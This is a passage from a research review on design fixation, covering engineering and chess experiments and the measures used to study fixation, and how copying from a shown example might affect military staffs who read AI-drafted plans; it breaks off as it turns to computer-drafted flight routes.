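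It is also unclear which chess players officers resemble. A Candidate Master has played a great many games and learned the result of each. Few officers can have planned nearly as many operations, and they often don't clearly learn whether the plans they rejected would have worked. The ordinary experts are therefore a more cautious comparison than the Grandmasters, even for an experienced staff.

Some evidence from outside games comes from radiology. After finding one abnormality in an image, radiologists sometimes miss a second one that they would readily see if it were the only one. This resembles the difference between the two-solution and one-solution problems. Sheridan and Reingold think biased attention could be responsible, but they note that researchers still dispute the cause.

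### Ideas that come from someone else

The chess players remembered the smothered mate themselves, whereas officers are given an AI draft. The loop could still start if the draft resembles plans the officers already know, since reading it would bring those plans to mind. The chess experiments don't show what happens when the plan is new to the officers.

A finding about memory suggests that an idea from outside can have a similar effect. In their review, Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment in which people tried to name the American states. Those who received several state names as examples recalled fewer names than those who received none, an effect psychologists call part-set cueing. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the examples become so active in memory that they get in the way of the other names, much as the smothered mate got in the way of the shorter one.

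The shared mechanism is a proposal for others to test. Failing to recall a state resembles missing a deception plan only partly, because someone who can't think of Nebraska has known the name for years and only needs to retrieve it. A staff has to remember that deceptions exist and also invent the plan.

Scientific American's article describes doctors who take over a patient from a colleague and accept the diagnosis in the file, which can keep them from noticing details that contradict it. This case is closer to planning because the doctor starts with someone else's idea and can still examine the patient afresh, much as a staff given an AI draft can still study the problem itself. But the article gives no figures for how often this happens, and the doctors may simply be trusting a colleague who has already done the work.

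## How seeing an example changes what engineers design

In dozens of experiments, design researchers have given designers an example solution along with the problem, so that the designers start from someone else's idea, much as a doctor does when accepting a colleague's diagnosis.

In 1991, Jansson and Smith published the first of these experiments, modeled partly on earlier research on mental set, in *Design Fixation*. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) quotes Jansson and Smith's definition, which called designers' adherence to a set of ideas "blind." Calling it blind is a claim about what designers notice, but the evidence was the designers' drawings.

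### A bicycle rack, a measuring cup and a coffee cup

Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or an inexpensive, spill-proof coffee cup. In each experiment, half of the students received only the problem, and the other half also saw a sketch of an example solution. Smith reports in a later chapter, *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, that in all three tasks the two groups produced equal numbers of designs, but the students who had seen the example used its features far more often.

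For the bicycle rack, the researchers counted the designs that carried the bicycles on top of the car, used suction cups, or had railings for the tires. This list and the group sizes below come from 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an anonymous reader's outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site, so they are less certain than Smith's own account. Copying a roof rack is not clearly a mistake, because many good racks sit on the roof. The other two tasks tested whether students would also copy bad features.

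Thirty-one students in a senior mechanical engineering course designed a measuring cup for blind cooks, 15 without an example and 16 with one. The cup needed an overflow device, presumably because a blind cook can't see when to stop pouring. The example had none, and the students who saw it tended to leave one out too. Copying a part can't explain that omission, so they seem to have adopted the example's idea of what the cup had to do.

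The example coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a straw that leaked. This time the instructions described these faults and prohibited straws and mouthpieces. Students who had seen the cup drew them anyway. Smith concludes that the example came back to mind involuntarily and that people could not suppress it.

Careless reading could also explain the forbidden straws, but a later experiment makes that less likely. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) describes a study in which Chrysikou and Weisberg had psychology undergraduates think aloud, partly to check that they had understood the instructions. These students also copied faulty features.

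In one experiment, Jansson and Smith also scored the designs on fluency, flexibility, originality and practicality. By these measures, the group that saw the example produced less creative designs. Both groups drew the same number of designs, so the difference must have come from scores other than fluency.

Finally, the researchers gave a similar exercise to thirteen professional engineers, who volunteered through the head of their structural design department at a large company in Fort Worth, Texas. The engineers fixated too, which suggests that professionals aren't immune. But if the researchers split them evenly, each group had only six or seven people, far too few to show whether professionals copy less than students do.

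Smith and two other colleagues found the same copying outside engineering. In 1993 they asked people to invent toys. Half of them first saw three examples, all of which were electronic, used a ball and involved a lot of physical activity. Other participants drew creatures from an imaginary planet, and the examples for that task all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. As before, the groups produced the same number of ideas, but those who had seen examples used the shared features more. They did so even when the researchers asked for ideas as different from the examples as possible.

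### Counting copies, ideas and kinds of idea

Design researchers usually measure feature repetition, fluency (the number of designs) and variety (the number of different kinds of design). Suppose an engineer who has seen the example coffee cup, which has a straw, draws five cups, three with straws, one with a snap-on lid and one with a spring valve. Three of her designs repeat the straw. Her fluency is five, but her variety is three because the straws count as one kind. A colleague who saw no example draws four cups, none with a straw, and each works in a different way, so his fluency is lower than hers but his variety is higher.

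Feature repetition is the easiest of these measures to score, because a cup either has a straw or doesn't. It can also be compared with a baseline group, which shows how often people think of straws without help. But the researcher has to decide in advance which features matter.

Researchers measure fluency by counting ideas, so they need a rule for where one idea stops and the next begins. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) asked students how a growing child could avoid needing a series of bicycles. They counted suggestions that could all fit on the same bicycle as one idea, but two different ways to build the wheel as two. Other researchers use different rules, and some also remove ideas that repeat an earlier one.

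Variety takes the most judgment to measure. Perttula and Liikkanen recommend counting the different working principles a designer uses for each main function, such as keeping the coffee in and letting the drinker get at it. They complain that most experiments with examples have relied on a plain count of designs, which can't show whether five designs are of five different kinds or all the same kind.

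Another difficulty affects all three measures. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly point out in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks* that in an open-ended task, researchers can't easily tell whether a designer overlooked a kind of solution or considered and rejected it.

### Mechanical engineers and other designers

The first attempts to repeat Jansson and Smith's result mostly failed. A University of Sydney group that included Terry Purcell and John Gero found that apparent fixation often depended on how well people already knew existing products of the type they were designing. Someone who draws a roof rack after seeing an example may be remembering a rack they already knew rather than copying the example.

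Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, therefore ran a stricter test. They used a problem from the original experiments, chosen to control for this familiarity, and recruited designers from the original discipline, mechanical engineering, at the same level of experience, as well as designers from other disciplines. Some participants saw the original picture and others saw a new one. The researchers found clear fixation only among the mechanical engineering designers who saw the original picture.

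Later work also contrasts engineers with industrial designers. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite Purcell and Gero's 1996 review for the finding that industrial design students produced more ideas in fixation experiments than mechanical engineering students did, and a 2014 study for the argument that industrial designers may resist fixation better.

Purcell and colleagues focus on one possible reason, that an example may fixate people when it uses principles from their own field. Perttula and Liikkanen read the whole series of Sydney experiments this way and add that the designers mostly copied the example's principles rather than its appearance. This explanation would fit the chess results, in which experts got stuck on patterns they knew well. Another possible explanation is that industrial designers learn in school to look for many different ideas. A comparison between professions can't separate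 these explanations, because their members differ in both what they know and how they have learned to work.

Under either explanation, officers would resemble the mechanical engineers. An AI draft based on doctrine uses principles that every officer on the staff has studied. And if industrial designers avoid fixation because they are trained to look for alternatives, the staffs Brender describes have had little practice at this, since they write up one plan and add two throwaways.

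The picture that caused no fixation is also a reason to be cautious about any single experiment. Most experiments use one or two examples, and a different sketch of the same kind of product might have had no effect.

### Fewer kinds of idea, but more novel ones

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan's meta-analysis, *Fixation or inspiration?* (2015), statistically combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to the example, and their ideas fell into fewer categories, as Jansson and Smith would have predicted. But the ideas were also more novel, and designers who copied more from the example tended to produce better solutions.

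These results are compatible because novelty is how unusual a single idea is, while variety is how much the ideas on a list differ from each other. The father's list has little variety because every party on it is a treasure hunt, but a treasure hunt set in space is novel if no child in the neighborhood has been to one. If he had come up with ideas on his own, he might have listed a bowling party, a pool party and a trip to the zoo, which are varied but not novel because every parent thinks of them.

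Sio and colleagues similarly suggest that a single, uncommon example may lead people to search more deeply within one unusual kind of solution instead of moving between different kinds. Consistent with this, the benefits for novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer examples and less common ones.

The link between copying and quality is weaker evidence because it is a correlation. Copying a good part may improve a design, but skilled designers may also be better at recognizing which parts are worth copying. The link would also depend on whether the example was sound. Jansson and Smith chose examples with faults, so copying from them could easily make a design worse.

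The meta-analysis suggests that officers who read an unusual and competent AI draft might write a better plan than they would have written alone, but that the three plans they bring to the commander might be more alike. A researcher who rated only the chosen plan would see the improvement without noticing that the plans had become more similar.

Combining 43 studies makes the result more secure for the kind of task those studies used, but not for other kinds. Crilly and Cardoso observe that fixation researchers have mostly studied the first stage of design, using open-ended problems that suggest a physical product as the answer. Their report came out of a 2016 workshop whose participants included Smith and Bilalić. They describe the field as productive but seldom critical of its own methods. Later researchers, and some earlier ones, have raised specific doubts about what the measures show.

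### Would people have had the same ideas anyway?

Perttula and Liikkanen argue that an example can reduce the variety of ideas people produce without narrowing their thinking. People asked for ideas usually start with the most common ones. If the example is a common idea, those who see it have one fewer easy answer to give, because the example already covers it.

Suppose nearly everyone asked to design a bicycle rack for a car thinks first of the roof, then the trunk, then the trailer hitch. A student who hasn't seen an example draws all three. A student who has been shown a roof rack sees no point in drawing another, so she draws only the other two. The researchers record three kinds of idea for the first student and two for the second, although both considered the same three racks. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

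They had tested the argument in an earlier experiment. Half of the participants saw several examples at the start, and the other half saw them after working for twenty minutes. Those who saw the examples at the start covered significantly fewer kinds of solution. This result fits the argument, but ordinary fixation could also explain it, because the other group had twenty minutes to think before seeing the examples.

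A better test is whether people who saw the example repeat its features more often than the baseline group. They should if the example drew them toward its own solution, but not if it only used up an easy answer. Perttula and Liikkanen also reason that lower variety alone would favor their explanation, while extra ideas from the example's own category would favor conformity.

By that test, sampling can't be the whole explanation. In Jansson and Smith's experiments, students who had seen the example used its features far more often than students who had not, and Sio and colleagues found more example-related ideas across the studies they combined. Four legs and a tail are common features for an imaginary creature, so many people in the baseline group must have drawn them too, but people who had seen the examples drew them more often.

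But Perttula and Liikkanen also offer a more innocent reason for repetition, which is that designers often work on one part of a product at a time and reuse the rest from an earlier solution. An engineer trying a new way to attach the rack may keep the example's tire railings because every rack needs something to hold the tires. She is still making progress and knows what she has reused. Such reuse can't explain why students drew straws after being told not to, but it could account for much of the harmless copying.

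Both points apply to a staff. If the AI draft uses artillery, and the officers would have thought of artillery first anyway, they lose nothing as long as they go on to consider the deception. The draft then counts as one of their three COAs. They may also have good reasons to reuse its supply plan in every COA. A count of copied features would treat the supply plan and the artillery alike, although only the artillery determines what kind of plan the draft is.

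Perttula and Liikkanen also question whether the effect lasts. In their own research, people produced fewer new ideas as a session went on, but those ideas became more unusual. Participants in many of the experiments with examples produced only three or four ideas, so the effect might wear off in someone who kept going. This limits what the experiments show about a design team that works for months, but a military staff normally stops at about three courses of action, which is the stage the experiments cover.

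### Do detailed examples just make people write more?

Many researchers after Jansson and Smith found that people who saw an example produced fewer ideas, and took this as a sign of fixation. Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the simpler possibility that people who see an example, which is usually a careful sketch with notes, may assume their own ideas should look like that. People who see no example can write a few words, such as "adjustable frame", and go on to the next idea.

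They reanalyzed three sets of data to check. In the first, 55 first-year engineering students at Cambridge had ten minutes for the problem about the growing child. The instructions asked everyone to use both sketches and writing. About half of the students also saw a drawing of a bicycle with parts that could be swapped for larger ones. The two groups produced:

| | No example (28 students) | Example (27 students) |
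|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 67 | 40 |
| Ideas in words only | 34 | 1 |
| Ideas with a sketch and words | 32 | 39 |
| Ideas for a bicycle | 40 | 36 |
| Ideas for something else | 27 | 4 |

The average student produced 2.4 ideas without the example and 1.5 with it, a difference of about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions. The difference came entirely from ideas described only in words. For ideas that had both a sketch and words, the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. Two evaluators also scored how detailed each idea was, from 1 to 5, and the students with the example averaged 3.7, compared with 2.7 for the others.

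The instructions may have contributed, since they introduced the drawing as an example of how students should present their ideas. In the second set of data, the example came with no such advice. Thirty master's students in industrial design at Delft had half an hour for the same problem. The baseline group, which saw no example, averaged 10.3 ideas per student, and the group that saw one averaged 8.5. With so few students, that difference could be chance. The baseline group wrote 13 of its 155 ideas in words only, while the other group wrote none of its 127 that way. Without those 13, the baseline group would still have had more ideas, so the level of detail explains only part of this smaller gap. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the overall pattern in two of their three data sets.

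Their explanation seriously weakens fluency, the number of ideas produced, as a measure of fixation. It weakens the original findings less, because Jansson and Smith's two groups drew the same number of designs and differed in what the designs contained. The first analyses of the Cambridge and Delft data also found signs of fixation other than the number of ideas, with repetition of the example at Cambridge and lower diversity at Delft.

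The table also shows less variety among the ideas of students who saw an example. The problem did not require a bicycle, and students without an example proposed some very different solutions, such as a new means of transport or somehow controlling people's height. Forty percent of their ideas were for something other than a bicycle, compared with 10 percent in the group that saw an example. But 20 of those 27 ideas were quick notes without a sketch. Among ideas with both a sketch and words, the shares were 22 percent (seven ideas) and 10 percent (four ideas), so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12.

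The students who saw the bicycle may never have thought of anything else, or they may have had other ideas and left them out because they couldn't see how to draw them properly in ten minutes. We can't tell which from the drawings. For a staff, the result might be much the same either way, because the commander never hears of an idea that nobody writes down. An officer who has just read a finished AI draft, with a task organization and a page for each phase, might hesitate to write "fake a river crossing?" on the whiteboard beside it.

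The level of detail may also affect how people rate ideas. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research showing that the same sort of idea looks more creative in a good sketch than in a poor one, so an example that prompts better drawings could raise the scores of those who saw it. Other research links more detail with lower originality scores, so the direction of any overall bias is uncertain.

### Getting stuck on one's own first idea

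People in the baseline group of a fixation experiment see no example, but they soon have a first idea of their own. The experiments still treat them as free to think of anything. *Design and other types of fixation* (1996), Purcell and Gero's review of their experiments, opens with the familiar complaints that students commit to a solution too early and that working designers find it hard to give up an idea they have developed.

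Leahy, Daly and colleagues (2020) tested this with beginning engineers in *Design fixation from initial examples*. According to the University of Michigan's summary for the public, *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020), about 120 students designed either a spill-proof coffee cup or a bicycle rack for a car, as Jansson and Smith's students had. Half saw an example, while the other half began by producing their own design without seeing one. Everyone then had thirty minutes to think of more designs.

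The researchers compared each student's later designs with the first design that student had seen, which was either the example or the student's own. Students who started with their own design stayed closer to it than the others stayed to the example. They also produced more designs, so counting only the number of designs would have made them seem less fixated.

Neroni and colleagues found a similar effect in a task that didn't need judges to score the designs. Engineers at Cambridge used a computer game to design bridges that had to carry a train at the lowest possible cost. In some trials, a bridge would hold only if it used every available anchor point. In others, such a bridge still held, but one that used fewer points was cheaper. The engineers were not shown an example, but those who had settled into using every anchor point missed cheaper bridges that the others found, much as Luchins's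 participants missed simpler solutions to his water-jar problems.

These results are consistent with Jansson and Smith's finding that people who see an example with a straw draw more straws than people who don't, which holds even if the second group keeps drawing lids. But they change what the comparison means. The example may move people from one narrow set of ideas to another, whereas researchers had assumed that it took away their freedom to explore.

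One weakness of Leahy and colleagues' comparison is that a person's ideas tend to resemble one another for many reasons. A student who worked on pumps last summer may put a valve in her first cup and her fourth, and she might have put one in the fourth even if the first had been different. To show that a first idea causes the later ones, researchers would have to change the first idea and see whether the later ones change with it. They do this with examples when they hand them out at random. The evidence that examples influence designers is therefore stronger than the evidence that designers' first ideas influence their later ones, even though the measured similarity was greater for their own ideas.

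The finding gives a military staff a fairer picture of planning without AI. Officers who never see an AI draft will still have a first idea, and they may defend it more stubbornly than they would defend an AI's. On this evidence, an AI draft could even make them less attached to their own idea. The University of Michigan's summary suggests that a design from an outside source may motivate people to search for new ideas.

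However, a shared example can reduce variety across a group, an effect Leahy and colleagues did not measure. Students without an example each start from their own design, so sixty of them can produce a wide range of designs even if none moves far from a first idea. If all sixty see the same example, they start from the same design. Similarly, an artillery officer and an intelligence officer who each cling to their own plan still give the staff two plans to discuss, whereas a shared draft may give them only one. Separate plans lose this advantage if the commander has already told everyone which plan he wants.

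### Which measures hold up

The repetition of the example's features is the finding that best withstands alternative explanations. Random assignment and a baseline group rule out the possibility that people would have used those features just as often without seeing the example. Some people also included straws, which the instructions forbade, and a tendency to produce fewer, more detailed ideas can't explain that. The repetition shows that the example influenced people, although the influence may be harmless or even useful.

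The drop in variety is probably also real, since Sio and colleagues found it across many studies, but its size is uncertain. Some of it may arise because the example was itself a common idea, so people who saw it didn't list that idea as their own, and some because rough ideas went unrecorded. Researchers could reduce both problems by counting the example as one of the kinds considered and by asking for the same level of detail from the groups with and without an example.

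Fluency, the number of ideas a designer produces, is a poor measure of fixation. Some researchers have found that designers produce fewer ideas after seeing an example, others have found no difference, and a few, including Purcell and Gero in 1992, have found more. Fluency would also be of little use with a planning staff. Doctrine already asks for three courses of action, so a fixated staff and an open-minded one would both deliver three. A researcher would have to read them to find out how many kinds of plan they contained.

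## What strengthens or weakens fixation on an example

The person who gives designers an example controls which one they see, when they see it and what they are told about it. Researchers have varied these factors, along with the designers' experience and working methods, to measure the effects on copying and the variety of ideas. Some of the evidence is good, but for several conditions it comes from only one small experiment each.

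### How many examples, and how common

The best evidence on the number of examples is the meta-analysis by Sio and colleagues, which found more benefit from a single, uncommon example. However, the studies it compares also differed in other ways. If researchers who showed one example tended to allow more time than those who showed four, the extra time may have produced the benefit.

Fixation may also depend on how similar the examples are to each other. In a 1993 study, people inventing toys saw three examples and copied the features all three shared. Three toys with nothing in common might have had a different effect. Chan and colleagues (2024) varied the diversity of examples in an experiment with 182 people, but they describe it as only a step toward a theory of how people use examples.

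Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) tested commonness more directly in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*. They distinguished restrictive examples, which develop a product in a way people already know, from expansive ones, which add something original. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, illustrate the difference with shopping carts. Adding an advertising panel is restrictive, but adding a display provided by someone other than the supermarket is expansive. The 2013 paper reports that in the 2011 experiment, people who saw an expansive example had more original ideas than people who saw none. People who saw a restrictive example had fewer and less creative ideas.

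Viswanathan and Linsey (2011), in *Understanding Fixation*, cite another experiment in which common examples caused fixation and novel ones did not. They also cite an exception, in which people looking for a replacement for a boat's oars saw a bicycle. They consider the bicycle a very common solution to this problem, yet it stimulated creative ideas. Because a bicycle runs on land, the participants still had to work out how to apply the idea to a boat, which may have left them more room for their own ideas.

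Designers can also avoid an example in one respect and follow it in another. *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, 2018) reports on 303 engineering students at Cambridge, including the 55 described earlier who worked on the problem of the growing child. Some saw a bicycle with parts that could be swapped for larger ones, and others saw one with telescoping tubes. Those who saw the telescoping bicycle produced fewer telescoping ideas, and more ideas with swappable parts, than those who saw the other one. They seem to have avoided the mechanism they were shown, perhaps because it was already taken. But in every group that saw the telescoping bicycle, at least 84 percent of the ideas were bicycles, compared with 60 percent in the baseline group.

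An officer who has read a plan to suppress air defenses with artillery might propose using aircraft instead. He may feel that he is no longer following the draft, but he still hasn't considered deceiving the enemy.

### Pictures, words and unfinished examples

If an AI draft reaches the staff as text without a usable map, the text format probably does little to protect them from fixation. *Give design a break*, a study of industrial design students who worked on the same problem, reports fixation both in those who saw a picture of a solution and in those who read a description of it. The result is also a reason not to count on design training to prevent fixation, even though other researchers had found industrial designers more resistant than engineers.

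A concrete part is easier to copy than the principle behind it. When Vasconcelos and colleagues told students to use features of the bicycle with swappable parts, 57 percent of their ideas contained at least one of its physical features. Only 12 percent used the principle of swappable parts, a smaller share than in the baseline group. With the telescoping bicycle, however, students encouraged to copy used the principle more often than those given no instruction. The researchers suspect that telescoping was easier to recognize.

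These studies compare ways of presenting an example, but they don't compare rough examples with finished ones. Cheng, Mugge and Schoormans came closer in 2014, when they proposed reducing fixation by showing designers only part of a photograph. An incomplete example gives designers less to copy and leaves them something to work out. The reanalysis of the Cambridge data suggested that a finished example may also make designers reluctant to record rough ideas. But no participant in these studies read anything as long or thorough as a complete course of action.

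### Showing the example later

Perttula and Liikkanen's participants covered more kinds of solution when they saw the examples only after twenty minutes of work. The delay may have prevented fixation or just given people time to think, but the difference hardly matters to someone deciding when to show an example, because people keep the ideas they wrote down before seeing it.

Howard and colleagues describe earlier research in the packaging industry, in which professionals brainstormed for thirty minutes before seeing ideas from similar design tasks. The examples helped them produce more ideas, and more appropriate ones. Examples from their own industry worked as well as those from elsewhere. But nobody saw the examples at the start, so the study can't show that the delay was responsible.

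The best time to show an example may also depend on how closely it resembles the problem. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) summarizes a 2008 experiment by Tseng and others. Information that clearly resembled the problem influenced people's solutions even if they saw it before they started, but relevant information that looked unrelated influenced them only if they saw it after they had begun work. For example, a man who reads about how bees cool a hive probably won't think of his stuffy attic, but he might if he has already spent a morning trying to cool it.

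An AI draft written for the staff's own mission closely resembles the problem, so it is likely to influence the officers no matter how early they read it. An account of a deception in an old campaign might not affect them until they have struggled with the problem for a while.

However, waiting doesn't guarantee an open mind. The beginning engineers who started with their own design stayed closer to it than others did to an example. A staff that postpones reading the draft may have settled on its own plan by then.

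### Experienced engineers

At a workshop in 2008, Linsey and colleagues gave 31 participants, most of them engineering professors, 45 minutes to invent ways of shelling peanuts without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa. Nine received only the problem. Twelve also saw an example, a machine that crushed the shells in a gasoline-powered press. It was complicated, expensive and likely to damage the peanuts, faults the researchers thought would be obvious to anyone with a graduate degree in engineering. The researchers showed the other ten the same machine but also helped them with a breakdown of the job into steps, analogies such as husking and peeling, a list of natural energy sources and a rough calculation.

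The twelve participants who saw only the example machine produced fewer ideas than the nine who saw no example. They also reused more of the machine's features and more often proposed a gasoline engine.

The professors who received help did better than the twelve who did not. They used a smaller share of the machine's features, proposed fewer gasoline engines and drew on more sources of energy. But chance would produce differences this large about 8% of the time, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually require. The list of energy sources also gave the professors some of the ideas that the researchers then counted.

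Afterward, both groups that had seen the machine said it had influenced them, but those without help tended to think the influence was good. Linsey and colleagues think they were mistaken, partly because these professors had fewer ideas. That reason is doubtful, since people who see a detailed example may just record fewer, fuller ideas. But recording ideas differently wouldn't explain the gasoline engines, which the professors apparently did not see as a sign of harm.

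Viswanathan and Linsey gave the same problem to 19 final-year engineering students and compared them with the professors. The professors had more ideas in every condition. Among the students, neither seeing the machine nor getting the help made a measurable difference, and those who had never seen the machine used most of its features anyway. Viswanathan and Linsey conclude that experts produce more ideas but also fixate more. The claim that experts fixate more is shaky, because each group had only six or seven students. Different people also scored the two sets of designs, and they disagreed by 55 percent about how many of the machine's features appeared.

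People without design training can fixate too. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, gave 89 undergraduates the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems from the original experiments. The students fixated, so fixation can't require an example that matches the designer's expertise, contrary to what Purcell and colleagues had suggested. Such a match might still add to the effect.

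On this evidence, experience gives designers more ideas without stopping them from copying, which resembles the chess results.

A colleague from another profession may reduce fixation more than further experience in one's own. Crilly (2019), in *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, retells how the industrial designer Kenneth Grange worked on a British train. Locomotives had always had buffers for shunting carriages. Grange pressed for a cleaner shape, and this train turned out not to need buffers because it would never be uncoupled. The chief engineer acknowledged that his side had overlooked this. This is one story from people looking back on a success, but Crilly points out that detailed accounts of real projects are rare and that most of the research consists of experiments, often with students.

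### Teams and models

Most fixation experiments test people individually, but military plans are written by a staff. Howard and colleagues gave twelve teams of four master's students the three tasks from Jansson and Smith's experiments, each with its example. In the first session, before anyone had mentioned fixation, the teams produced 86 designs with 76 fixation elements, the features that the researchers treated as signs of copying. Discussion among four people didn't prevent copying. But no students worked alone for comparison, so the study can't show whether teams copy more or less than individuals.

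Teams may also overrate how well they are doing. Linsey and colleagues cite research on brainstorming in which people in groups felt more productive but produced fewer ideas each than people working alone. A lively meeting about an AI draft could therefore leave officers believing they had explored widely when they had not.

Evidence is mixed on whether building and testing models reduces fixation. The psychologist Robert Youmans reported in 2011 that physical models reduced fixation, although his participants still repeated features of a flawed example. Viswanathan and Linsey, however, list physical models among the possible causes of fixation. In separate work, they investigated whether the effort already spent on a model makes designers less willing to abandon it.

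Testing can fail to prevent fixation, as the bridge-building game shows. The 36 engineers who played it could test a bridge as often as they liked (Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, 2017, *Studying Design Fixation with a Computer-Based Task*). Of those who began with five bridges that needed every anchor point, 83 percent later used every point at least once when a cheaper bridge would have held, compared with 44 percent of the other group.

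The two groups ran about the same number of tests, so a lack of testing doesn't explain why the first group got stuck. Each test showed whether a bridge held, and the expensive bridges did. Some participants tested one bridge and moved on to the next problem, a habit the researchers call "stop if it works." An engineer whose overpriced bridge carries the train has no reason to look further, unlike a chess player who sees that a familiar move is a blunder.

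### Warnings, forbidden features and demonstrations

In 1993, Smith and his colleagues tested the simplest remedy for fixation, which is to tell people about it. They told some participants that examples like the ones they had seen restrict creativity, and asked them to try not to restrict their ideas. Those participants copied as much as people who had received no warning.

Howard and colleagues had more success with a lecture. After the first session, their teams learned how the brain makes associations and how these can lead to fixation. They then worked on a second task. Before a third, they learned the Bad Ideas Method, in which people invent deliberately bad ideas, work out what is wrong with them and turn them into good ones. Different teams did the tasks in different orders, so the sessions can be compared task by task. The number of fixation elements per design was:

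| Task | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After learning the Bad Ideas Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Coffee cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Copying fell on all three tasks after the lecture. But every team heard the lecture, so practice could explain some of the drop. The teams also counted the fixation elements in their own designs at the end of the morning, when they knew what the lecture was supposed to achieve. By the third session, copying on two of the tasks had returned to about its starting level or higher. The students may have been tired, the new method may have slowed them down, or the lecture's effect may have worn off within an hour or so. Because every team had the sessions in the same order, the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

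Telling designers what is wrong with a particular example gives them something definite to check. Chrysikou and Weisberg gave one group a description of the example's problematic elements and told another group to avoid reproducing them. The description alone didn't help, but the instruction eliminated fixation. In *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), they reported a similar result from two experiments but claimed only that such instructions can diminish fixation.

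Jansson and Smith's ban on straws was just as specific, but it failed. The difference may be because people often pay more attention to an example than to the instructions printed with it. Chrysikou and Weisberg tested their students one at a time, filmed them and had them think aloud, which probably made the instructions harder to skip. Thinking aloud can't be the whole reason, because the second experiment in their 2005 paper also included 60 people who worked silently.

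Vasconcelos and colleagues tested instructions of different strengths on their Cambridge students. The percentages of ideas that contained at least one of the example's physical features were:

| Instruction about the example's features | Bicycle with swappable parts | Telescoping bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline group, no example | 12 | 36 |
| Make sure you do not use them | 8 | 64 |
| Avoid using them | 21 | 38 |
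| No instruction | 11 | 36 |
| Consider using them | 44 | 64 |
| Make sure you use them | 57 | 62 |

Students generally copied more when the researchers encouraged it, but discouraging or forbidding copying had no statistically clear effect compared with giving no instruction. Among students forbidden to copy the telescoping bicycle, 64 percent copied it anyway.

The table also shows that students without an instruction used the example's features no more often than the baseline group. The prohibition may therefore have achieved nothing because there was no extra copying to remove. Chrysikou and Weisberg's students did copy when nobody told them not to, so a warning could reduce their copying. Results on warnings conflict partly because some experiments, at least by the measure they used, produced no fixation for a warning to reduce.

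They also conflict because the researchers meant different things by "warning". A student can find and remove a forbidden straw from her drawing more easily than she can check it for restricted creativity. But she may be able to follow such a specific prohibition without changing much else. Nearly all of the Cambridge students' ideas were bicycles, whatever instruction they received. An officer told not to reuse the draft's gun positions could comply and still hand in another artillery plan.

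In *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*, Neroni and Crilly (2020) tried to make the warning personal. They recruited 168 students online but excluded 59 who did not complete the activities properly. One group solved water-jar problems and then learned whether they had missed a simpler solution. A second group read a lesson about fixation that described the same water-jar task, and had to pass a quiz on the lesson. A third group did ordinary arithmetic.

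Everyone then searched grids of letters for the shortest path that spelled out words. The same long path worked in six grids, and the seventh could be solved by either that path or a shorter one. In the group that had seen its own fixation demonstrated, 72 percent still took the long path, compared with 94 percent of the group that had read the lesson and 92 percent of the arithmetic group.

The lesson therefore made no measurable difference, while the demonstration helped about one person in five. The last grid had only the short solution. Two-thirds of the demonstration group failed it, compared with 74 percent of the lesson group and 82 percent of the arithmetic group, but those differences could easily be chance.

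The demonstration may also have taught students to look for a shortcut rather than to be more cautious in general. The letter grids follow the same pattern as the water jars, so students who had just missed a shortcut in the first task had good reason to expect another. The two tasks were only minutes apart, and Neroni and Crilly acknowledge that they don't know whether the benefit would last or extend to design.

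Their result may help explain why Howard and colleagues' lecture seemed to work when the online lesson did not. The lecture ended with three problems that the students tried to solve before hearing the answers. Any students who got stuck would have seen their own fixation as well as heard it explained. Neither study tested this directly.

For the conditions and remedies covered here, the evidence comes to this:

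| Condition or remedy | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples | More novel and better ideas | One meta-analysis, which compares studies that differ in other ways |
| Less common example | More original ideas | Well supported, with one apparent exception |
| Text instead of a picture | People still fixate | One study |
| Unfinished example | Possibly less fixation | Little direct evidence |
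| Example shown after work has begun | More kinds of idea | One direct comparison, with two possible explanations |
| More design experience | More ideas, but no immunity to copying | Copying by experts well supported; contradictory on whether they copy more than novices |
| Working in a team | Teams copy too | No comparison with individuals |
| Building or testing a model | Unclear | Contradictory |
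| General warning or lecture | Often none | Contradictory |
| Instruction to avoid specific faults | Sometimes fewer of those faults | Contradictory |
| Demonstration of one's own fixation | Less reliance on a familiar method | One study, with puzzles |

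## What happened when pilots and dispatchers were shown computer-drafted routes

In the design experiments, people saw a sketch of a single product. An AI draft is a whole plan, and its readers plan for a living. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, came closer to that situation by showing airline pilots a complete computer-drafted route for a flight they had to replan. (This is Philip Smith of Ohio State University, not the psychologist who studied coffee cups with Jansson.)

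Airliners rarely follow their original flight plan exactly. When a storm grows or a runway closes, the crew and the airline's dispatchers on the ground have to change the route. They build a new one from named points on the map and the airways that connect them, weighing safety, fuel, time and comfort. The choice depends heavily on a weather forecast that may be wrong.

### Three versions of one planning program

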